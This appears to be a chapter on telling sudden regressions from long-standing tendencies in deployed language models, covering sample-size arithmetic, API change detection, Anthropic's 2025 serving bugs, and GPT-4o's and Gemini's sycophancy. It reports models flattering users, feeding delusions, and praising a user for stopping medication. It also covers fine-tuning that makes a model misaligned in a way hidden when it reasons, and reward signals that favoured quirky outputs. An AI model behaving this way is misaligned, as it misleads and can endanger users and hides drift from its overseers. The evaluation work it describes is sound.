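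With 1,000 answers per version, the expected counts are 4 and 9 and the power falls to roughly 28%, so the test would miss a real doubling about seven times in ten. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, also a doubling, takes only about 1,140 answers per version because the gap in percentage points is four times as wide.

These figures assume independent answers. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between different wordings of the same question multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise 4,050 to about 12,000. Asking the same few questions thousands of times doesn't solve the problem. Kaplan notes that one well-known misalignment evaluation has eight questions, so it effectively has eight independent observations, however many answers it collects.

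Some claims of silent change rest on far less evidence. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts through several Claude models, three to five times each. One database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But the same prompts gave different results in repeated runs, and they list ordinary randomness among the possible causes of drift. If a model succeeds on each prompt 80% of the time and runs each once a day, then on average 16% of the prompts, or four out of 25, will pass on the first day and fail on the second with no change in the model.

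Their stronger point is that an overall score can hide a regression. Performance on the database and authentication tasks stayed stable across model versions, but it fell on tasks that required structured output. Kaplan saw the same thing in a preliminary run. A model trained on harmful advice had an alignment score only 2.6 points lower across seven dimensions combined, well within the noise, but its score on self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. A developer therefore needs enough questions in each category it cares about, which multiplies the amount of testing again.

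### Drift that disappears when the model reasons

Kaplan's most surprising result was about Qwen's reasoning. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its self-interest answers and those of the same model trained only on correct advice. Negative figures are worse.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
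| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. At 75%, the change was within ±3 points of zero, so the lack of a visible effect wasn't just due to a weak test. But the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. The pattern was the same on new medical questions, where the version trained on 75% harmful advice gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

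A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. That limit allows only a few sentences, and it usually cut the model off before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but less of it, and this result is less certain.

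Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it, and found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in under 2% of replies. He suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning may also allow its original safety training to take effect again. Part of the effect arises because reasoning pushed every version towards 100% aligned, which left less room for differences, but this ceiling could not hide a 30-point gap.

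How long a model reasons is often a product setting, and operators shorten it to save time and money. Suppose a developer releases weights that have drifted, and they pass its tests, which it runs only with reasoning on. Three months later, the developer shortens the reasoning, and users see the model's behaviour suddenly worsen. This would be a real regression in the product, with a clear date, but the weights would have changed three months earlier. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, and publishing the setting with the result.

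How far these numbers carry over to commercial systems is less clear. Both models are small, Kaplan caused the drift himself by fine-tuning, and he tested no closed models or provider updates. The evidence for the jump at 90% comes from one training run at each dose between 90% and 99%. Some of the comparisons with reasoning on also ran on different servers, which alone could change a result by up to 3 points. But his checks don't depend on model size, and a developer could apply them to any system they can question twice.

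### Watching an API from outside

Customers and researchers can monitor an API for changes without testing any particular behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by sending each API a single letter, "x", and asking for a single token. Some APIs also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These carry far more information than the token itself, because they can shift while the chosen token stays the same.

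The log probabilities fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the method needs its own kind of null test. The researchers collect answers from two periods, average each token's log probability in each period, and calculate

*S* = (1/*k*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods and *k* is the number of tokens. They then shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate *S* each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. In trials on models they had altered themselves, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions.

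Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. With 1.7 million responses, a three-sigma limit could have produced thousands of false alarms, so they flagged a change only when *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same because the weights are public. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the 37 changes remain unconfirmed.

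Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to LLM APIs, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they describe a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest answer. At the model's lowest randomness setting, such a prompt should sometimes give one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. To find these prompts, they send many short inputs three times each and keep any that produce different answers. They then sample each prompt 50 times as a reference and check it again later with only three requests.

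This costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods that see only the output. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compares features of the generated text, such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. Testing many features at once raises the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and 20 independent features are each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One remedy the paper uses is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.25% per feature in this example. The same risk and remedy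 apply to a developer that tracks dozens of misbehaviours after every release.

Other outsiders test the behaviour directly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias. By Kaplan's account, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests. A result like this matters more to users than a shift in the probabilities after the letter "x". But Kaplan adds that researchers don't report how small a change such studies could detect, and two tests can't show when the change happened or whether it lasted.

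None of the detection methods shows whether a change is for the worse. They react to new weights, a new prompt, new chips or new software. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens. Readings from inside a model have the same limitation. Kaplan measured how far fine-tuning moved Qwen's internal activity in a direction associated with power-seeking. Training on correct medical advice caused a shift about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content, yet the model trained on correct advice was no less aligned in its answers.

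A sensitive detector is best used as an alarm that takes little effort to run. When it goes off, someone still has to test the behaviour that matters and check whether its rate has risen from a baseline measured before the change. That baseline has to be recorded in advance, because the old version may no longer be available. A silent alarm isn't evidence about chronic tendencies, since a model can keep inventing citations at the same rate with no change to detect.

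### What benchmarks missed at Anthropic in 2025

Between August and September 2025, three separate faults in its serving stack degraded Claude's answers, and Anthropic's own tests failed to show it.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's servers started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for a coming version that could read much longer inputs. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong machines. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Sticky routing concentrated the damage on certain users. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

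The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put stray Thai and Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

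The third began with an attempted fix. To choose a token, the system first finds the most probable candidates, an operation called top-k. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations at two levels of numerical precision, which could rank different tokens first. On 26 August 2025 they deployed a fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had masked. To save time, the servers used an approximate version of top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. It failed only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests a server handles together). Even then, the same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour could change when engineers switched on debugging tools.

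Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution.

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried the change on a small group of users. The company admitted that these evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

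In its early weeks, the routing fault affected so few requests that even a good benchmark would probably have missed it. Suppose Claude normally fails 20% of a benchmark's tasks, but fails 40% when requests are misrouted. (The 20-point penalty is invented, as Anthropic published no figure.) If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by 0.16 points, to 20.16%. By the formula above, detecting that rise takes almost a million answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 answers from each period are enough. Both figures assume that the benchmark's requests are routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

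A narrower test would have been far better at detecting the stray characters. Thai script should almost never appear in answers to ordinary English questions, so even a few cases in a large sample would suggest a real change. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters before it deploys changes. But engineers can only write such a check once they know what to look for, which in this case they could have learned from users.

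### User complaints as evidence

User complaints about worse answers prompted the investigation that uncovered all three faults. The complaints began in early August, and by late August they were too frequent and persistent to attribute to chance. Anthropic says that specific descriptions, examples and patterns across different uses helped its engineers isolate the bugs. Users try far more tasks than any benchmark contains, and they do so on the real system.

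Early reports that GPT-4 had got worse were hard to distinguish from the complaints every popular model receives. In 2023 many people were already convinced of the decline, and a rumour spread that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose to save money, which the company denied. Scientific American reported that some enthusiasts took Chen and colleagues' first results as proof of what they had noticed themselves. The results did show a change in behaviour, but they didn't support the rumour, and one of the researchers confirmed that they weren't suggesting it.

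Users' expectations can lead them to complain even when the model has not changed. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws once the novelty had worn off. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the explanation sceptics favour. It is plausible because people who use a model every day will come across more of its failures, and people who have read that it is getting worse will look for them. But neither Willison nor Narayanan and Kapoor tested this hypothesis. It would have been wrong in August 2025, although it would have sounded just as reasonable then.

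The number of complaints also depends on how willing people are to report a problem, so it is not a failure rate. If a million people use a model, 2% of them encounter a certain fault each week, and 1% of those complain, there will be 200 complaints a week. Doubling the fault rate would raise that to 400, but a news story that tripled the share who complain would raise it to 600 with no change in the fault rate. Complaints can also understate a problem such as flattery, which users rarely object to.

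The content of complaints is therefore better evidence than their number. "It feels lazier this week" fits almost any cause, while "It put a Thai word in the middle of my English answer" is hard to explain by mood or expectation and gives an engineer something specific to search for in other cases. Reports are also stronger evidence if they began before the publicity, come from people who don't read the same forums, or cluster on one model or platform. When a complaint is about general quality, the developer can show users answers from the old and new versions side by side without saying which is which. If users can't tell them apart, expectation is a plausible explanation for the complaint.

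Comparing the dates of complaints and deployments can help to identify a cause, though a company that deploys changes every day will find some change near any spike in complaints. Outsiders often don't have the deployment dates. Willison suggested in 2023 that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in the dispute, because developers were building on a platform that changed in undocumented ways. Release notes would not have been enough in August 2025, however. Anthropic knew what it had deployed, but when negative reports spiked on 29 August, it did not at first connect them to that day's routing change.

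## When a regression sits on top of a tendency

A regression can worsen an existing tendency. Doctors call the equivalent pattern in disease acute-on-chronic. For example, an infection can suddenly worsen the function of kidneys that have worked poorly for years. Treating the infection may return the kidneys to their previous level of function, but it won't cure the chronic kidney disease.

A mixed case in a deployed model works the same way. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its replies for a year, and then an update raises the figure to 15%. Undoing the update brings it back to 5%. That fixes the problem only if 5% was acceptable, but the complaints may have stopped by then, and nobody may check whether it was.

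GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 was probably a regression on top of an existing tendency. The regression is well documented, but the evidence for the tendency is more scattered and comes mostly from later tests, other models and remarks by OpenAI.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its release note, which BGR reproduced, mentioned "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responds, meant to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. According to The Decoder, he also admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for piling on praise) and promised a fix.

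Over the weekend users posted examples. One user told GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, 2025). In a screenshot, ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of someone for deciding to come off their medication (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

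The update combined several training changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

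Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as this example shows. Its figures are invented because OpenAI published none. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.94 to 0.63. The flattering reply wins only when the primary signal's weight falls below about 56%. Suppose three changes each take 12 percentage points from that weight. Any one alone leaves it at 78%, where the honest reply still wins comfortably, so a developer that tested each change separately would approve all three. Together they leave it at 54%, and training starts to reward flattery.

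Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had no measurement to support the testers' unease. It launched the model because of the A/B test results and later called this the wrong decision.

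Kelsey Piper, a journalist whom Nolan quotes, guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become unbearable when every answer is flattering. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, a larger A/B test of the same kind would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

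OpenAI patched the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and said he hoped it would reach paying users later that day.

### Was the earlier version sound?

OpenAI's rollback of the update fixed the problem only if the earlier version was sound. A rollback shows that the developer thought the old version was better than the new one, but they could both be bad.

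OpenAI's statements give some reason to doubt that the earlier version it restored was free of sycophancy. The company said this version had "more balanced behavior", which is a comparison with the update it had just withdrawn. In the same statement, it said it was testing new fixes and would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Some of this work was presumably meant for future models, but OpenAI would have had less reason to announce it if it believed the restored version had no problem.

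On the Sunday before the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI's previous announced update was on 27 March, and *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) describes it as making GPT-4o feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". If OpenAI went back to the March version, it restored a version its chief executive had just criticised.

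OpenAI also disclosed that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, something in training must have been encouraging it before April. This suggests that the update weakened the check on an existing pressure towards sycophancy, though the check may have worked well enough until then that users didn't often meet flattery.

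Jeong (2026) takes the opposing view in *M-CARE*, a collection of reports on misbehaving models written in the style of medical case reports. He writes that before the update GPT-4o "was not pathologically sycophantic" and that the update introduced the condition. He gives no measurement from before the update, and his account relies on OpenAI's public statements. Elsewhere in the paper he attributes the failure to successive rounds of training that amplified sycophancy, and compares them to a treatment that made a disease worse. That description fits a mixed case better than a new condition. His two claims are compatible if "pathologically" means above some threshold, so that GPT-4o was mildly sycophantic before the update and severely so after it. On that reading, however, his claim doesn't support the conclusion that the rollback solved the problem.

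An earlier measurement could settle the matter, but OpenAI's release process had not produced one, and outsiders can't easily make one now. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated API model within weeks, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found more than a year later that the most recent fixed snapshot of GPT-4o was still the one from 20 November 2024. A researcher with access to that snapshot could measure how sycophantic GPT-4o was in late 2024, but not in the weeks before the April update or during it.

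OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a smaller incident a few weeks later that went differently. On 6 June 2025, the company rolled back a new snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. To detect an increase, OpenAI must have known the earlier level. It could therefore check whether the flags returned to that level after the rollback, and judge whether that earlier level was acceptable.

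### Tests after the rollback

The first public tests after the rollback were informal. A CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered a philosophical reading of the question, then said that no evidence supports any human being literally a deity. This was better than its reply to the self-declared prophet, although the prophet had made a claim and she asked a neutral question. It was also only one reply, and she would have had a one-in-twenty chance of getting a sensible answer even if ChatGPT still answered her question sycophantically 95% of the time.

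In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy. He also asked what those tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

Some of the best later evidence comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its successor, ChatGPT-5, in ChatGPT's own chat interface. ChatGPT-5 pushed back more and was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it was still more likely to be sycophantic than to push back, and it averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. So GPT-4o was still often sycophantic in these tests, months after the rollback. The conversations were meant to reveal whether a chatbot feeds delusions, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

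The API comparison in which ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed also included GPT-4o, whose rates of good and bad behaviour were roughly the same in mid-August 2025, when it was tested for a separate benchmark, and in early October. We would expect a tendency to produce steady rates under the same test. But the comparison covers only two dates, and the version of GPT-4o in the API may have differed from the one in ChatGPT.

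These tests make it hard to believe that going back one version removed the problem. They can't show what GPT-4o was like before April, because OpenAI may have changed the model again after the rollback, for better or worse.

### Sycophancy in other models

GPT-4o was probably already sycophantic before the update. Jeong himself cites research from 2022 and 2023 documenting how common sycophancy was in language models, and more recent studies cover many more models.

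In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. To find out whether this chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The chatbot's sycophancy was close to the market average, and there was no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. The comparison is good evidence of a tendency because every model received the same messages, but it covered only the first reply.

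The same study gives a reason to doubt that every sycophantic tendency does harm. On average, the chatbot's advice moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, apparently because its useful information outweighed its slant. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this benefit shrank, and people found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Existing models may already flatter users about as much as users like, which would help explain why the tendency persists and why users complained so quickly when an update increased it.

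Other measures give very different rates of sycophancy. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama did so in 47% to 73% of cases, depending on the language and the test. The GPT model, which the researchers describe as holding firm, still did so in 21% to 23% of cases on average. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage that Willison quotes.

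These percentages can't be ranked, because one study counts answers abandoned under deliberate pressure and the other counts ordinary conversations. They also may not measure the same trait, since a model that abandons correct answers under pressure won't necessarily praise bad poetry. Still, none of the percentages is near zero.

There is also evidence of improvement. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on debatable opinions. These models agreed with the user less than older models such as ChatGPT-3.5 did in earlier research, and more often stayed neutral. A tendency can therefore weaken from one generation to the next, as it did in these models, including GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. But staying neutral on a philosophical question is a fairly easy way to avoid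 sycophancy, so it is weak evidence that a model will tell someone their business plan is bad.

Research on training suggests why restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o would not remove all of its sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings on two forms of sycophancy. In one open model, the tendency to follow an answer suggested by the user appeared within the first few billion tokens of pre-training. The tendency to give up a correct answer after a simple challenge was largely absent from base models but present after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. GPT-4o's earlier versions had also been through both stages, but the experiments used other models and can't show how much of either form GPT-4o had.

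### A rise and return in Gemini

Google's Gemini models illustrate a mixed case more fully than GPT-4o does, because the older versions were still available for testing. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave the same 350 prompts to eight models from three generations over about two months. The prompts were designed to elicit sycophancy, for instance by demanding praise for the user's intelligence or asserting something false. Another model scored each reply from 1 (neutral or refusing) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise).

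With no special instructions, the Gemini 2.0 models averaged 1.90 for sycophancy and the 2.5 models 2.64. Keough's averages imply a figure of about 2.0 for the 3.0 models. Across all his test conditions, including those with added instructions against sycophancy, the best 3.0 model scored 1.42 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.43. Sycophancy rose sharply in the 2.5 models and returned to roughly its old level in the 3.0 models, so the repair undid the regression but left the tendency about where it had been. A comparison of only 2.5 with 3.0 would have shown a successful repair without revealing that the tendency remained.

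Keough's scores call for caution because he worked alone and his main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the model with the best score. Human raters checked a sample of the scores, but the five raters included Keough and three members of his family. A judge from another company, DeepSeek V3, scored replies 0.34 points lower on average. Subtracting that from every score would still leave the 2.0 models well above 1 and the gap between generations unchanged. Keough also found no sign that the Gemini judge favoured its own generation. The rise and fall in scores is therefore more trustworthy than their exact level. Because the prompts were adversarial, neither shows how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

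### Gemini's self-abasing replies

Another Gemini behaviour could be a mixed case. In the summer of 2025, users shared replies in which Gemini berated itself after failing at a task. Google described this as a bug, which usually means a specific mistake that engineers can find and remove. Later research suggests that a broader tendency lay behind these replies.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models related to Gemini, alongside models from other companies. The researchers put each model under pressure over several turns. In one condition, they asked a simple question and then twice rejected the answer in neutral terms. After eight turns, they rated over 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as containing high negative emotion, compared with below 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration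 score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and in the worst cases its replies became incoherent. Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell into self-deprecating spirals, but neither it nor Gemini Pro became incoherent.

Gemma's behaviour is a tendency of its weights under pressure. A recent update can't have caused it, because the weights are a fixed file that anyone can download. The evidence for Gemini is less direct, but it also suggests a tendency. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) questioned several models as a therapist might. Gemini described perfectionism, repeated apology and a fear of replacement, although no prompt had suggested that it was anxious or ashamed. These answers are better evidence of how Gemini tends to write about its own mistakes than of how Google trained it, since a model can produce a plausible story about itself as easily as about anyone else.

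None of these studies shows that Gemini's self-abasement became more frequent in the summer of 2025. Without rates from before and after, the evidence for a tendency is good, but a regression on top of it is unproven. Gemini could still have had both. Suppose a fault made it repeat itself when a task went badly. A model that responds calmly to failure would repeat something dull, while one with Gemma's tendency would repeat that it was a disgrace. Fixing the repetition would end the most startling examples, but the model would still put itself down when a user rejected its answer. Google could check this by running the same conversations on the versions before and after the fix.

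### What marks a mixed case

An evaluator needs results from the same test before the change, while it was live and after it was reversed. The table gives invented failure rates for four situations that look the same to someone who first measures during the incident.

| Situation | Before | During | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | near 0% | 15% | near 0% |
| Tendency alone | 15% | 15% | 15% |
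| Mixed case | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Regression in two stages | 5%, then 10% | 15% | 10% |

The last row may apply to GPT-4o, because Altman referred to "the last couple" of updates. If the March update had already made the model more sycophantic, part of the sycophancy that remained after the rollback was only a month old. A developer can tell this apart from a simple mixed case by testing a version from well before the incident.

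If *p*₀ is the old rate and *d* is the increase, the share of failures during the incident that the change caused is

*d* / (*p*₀ + *d*)

In the mixed case above, the update accounts for 10/15, or two-thirds, of the bad replies that users posted. The other third would have occurred anyway. A single screenshot therefore can't show that an update caused the behaviour in it, even when the update made that behaviour more common.

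These measurements can be made with small samples. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, about 140 independent replies from each version are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 15%. Checking whether any of the tendency remains after a rollback takes even fewer. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent replies is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. If GPT-4o's flattery had been anywhere near this common, a small test before each release would have supplied the missing baseline.

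By this standard, GPT-4o is probably a mixed case, but nobody has published the three measurements that would confirm it. OpenAI has admitted the regression, which has a known start date and a plausible mechanism. The evidence for an underlying tendency consists of OpenAI's remarks, tests run months later, and the finding that sycophancy appears in almost every model researchers examine.

### Two responses on two timescales

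A mixed case needs a quick response to the regression and a slower one to the tendency. The quick response is to undo the change, or to reduce its effects until that is possible. It has succeeded when the rate is back at its earlier level, which is 5% in the example above. The slower response is to lower that level, and the developer has to judge it against a target that doesn't depend on how the old version behaved.

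A rollback could bring the rate down from 15% to 5% within days, but it would stay at 5% indefinitely unless the developer also trained the model further. New training alone would leave users with the 15% rate for the weeks or months that training takes.

OpenAI announced responses to both the regression and the underlying tendency. After the prompt change and the rollback, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. ChatGPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in Kirgis and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with progress on the underlying tendency, but it was a new model and differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

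The slower response doesn't always require new training. In Keough's tests, telling the models to put truth above agreement with the user cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. Google could add such a line to a system prompt in an afternoon. It would then need to watch for side effects over a longer period, because in Pulipaka and colleagues' simulations a similar instruction made Gemini 3.8 Flash much worse at acknowledging what users had shared.

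A rollback can also destroy evidence needed to address the underlying tendency. Once the old version is back, the developer can no longer collect live replies from the faulty one, and may later retire both. The developer should save the faulty version and a sample of the prompts that caused trouble before the rollback, or during it if users are at risk. It can then run those prompts on the restored version in the same week, while people still remember why the result matters.

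## How widely the behaviour appears across domains

A failure rate is an average over everything people do with a model, so it doesn't show where the failures occur. Suppose models A and B each flatter users in 2% of replies, and each model's traffic is split equally among ten kinds of use, such as coding, medical questions and creative writing. Model A flatters in 2% of replies in every kind of use, while model B flatters in 20% of replies about creative writing and never anywhere else. Flattery is equally frequent in both models but far more pervasive in model A.

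The overall frequency of failure is Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the failure rate in domain *i* and *w*ᵢ is that domain's share of traffic. Pervasiveness is the number of domains (or languages, user groups or products) in which *p*ᵢ exceeds a tolerated rate. Model A exceeds a 1% tolerance in ten domains and model B in one, but model A exceeds a 5% tolerance in none. The count also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the uses, since splitting creative writing into poems, stories and scripts would raise model B's count from one to three. A list of domains with their rates is therefore more useful than a count.

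A domain can appear free of the behaviour only because evaluators tested it too little. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 independent replies without a failure, so checking ten domains takes about 3,000. Testing each domain separately is worthwhile because an overall score can miss a change in one dimension, as Kaplan found.

### The psychiatric precedent

Psychiatrists already treat breadth as a separate diagnostic criterion. *Diagnosing ADHD*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, summarises the standard criteria for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. A child needs at least six symptoms that have lasted six months or more, and several must occur in two or more settings, such as home and school. Separate criteria require clear evidence that the symptoms interfere with the child's life, and that no other mental disorder explains them better. The World Health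 Organization's current classification similarly requires the pattern in a personality disorder to be evident across a range of personal and social situations and to last at least two years.

Checking which settings a behaviour appears in can help locate its cause, in models as in children. If a child is restless only at school, the cause may be the school. Likewise, if a chatbot invents facts only in one company's app, the cause may be that app. It also helps to assess breadth, duration and harm separately, as the ADHD criteria do, because a behaviour can be widespread but harmless, or confined to one domain but dangerous.

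The two-setting threshold used for children doesn't suit AI models. Home and school cover most of a child's day, but a popular model has thousands of uses, so a fault that appears in two of them could still be very narrow. Developers also shouldn't wait for a fault to appear in a second setting before they act. For example, a model that recommends dangerous drug doses only when pharmacists ask still needs fixing.

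Symptoms at home and at school also suggest that the cause lies in the child, who is the main thing the two places have in common. Conversations about cooking and tax law share the same weights, but they may also share a system prompt, a harness and a set of servers, any of which could cause a behaviour that appears in both. But unlike a doctor, a developer can put exactly the same question to a model thousands of times in every setting.

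### OpenAI's goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. It gives no absolute rates, and OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

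Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for this option told the model to be playful and "unapologetically nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions in Nerdy replies, relative to the rate in all other replies, was therefore

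(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A Nerdy reply was about 78 times more likely than other replies to contain the word, assuming that few replies used it more than once. But the habit was not confined to Nerdy, since a third of the mentions came from other replies. Some of those were presumably legitimate, because people do ask for fantasy stories.

The Nerdy prompt explained only part of the behaviour. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (That figure is the share of datasets in which the preference appeared, not the size of the preference.)

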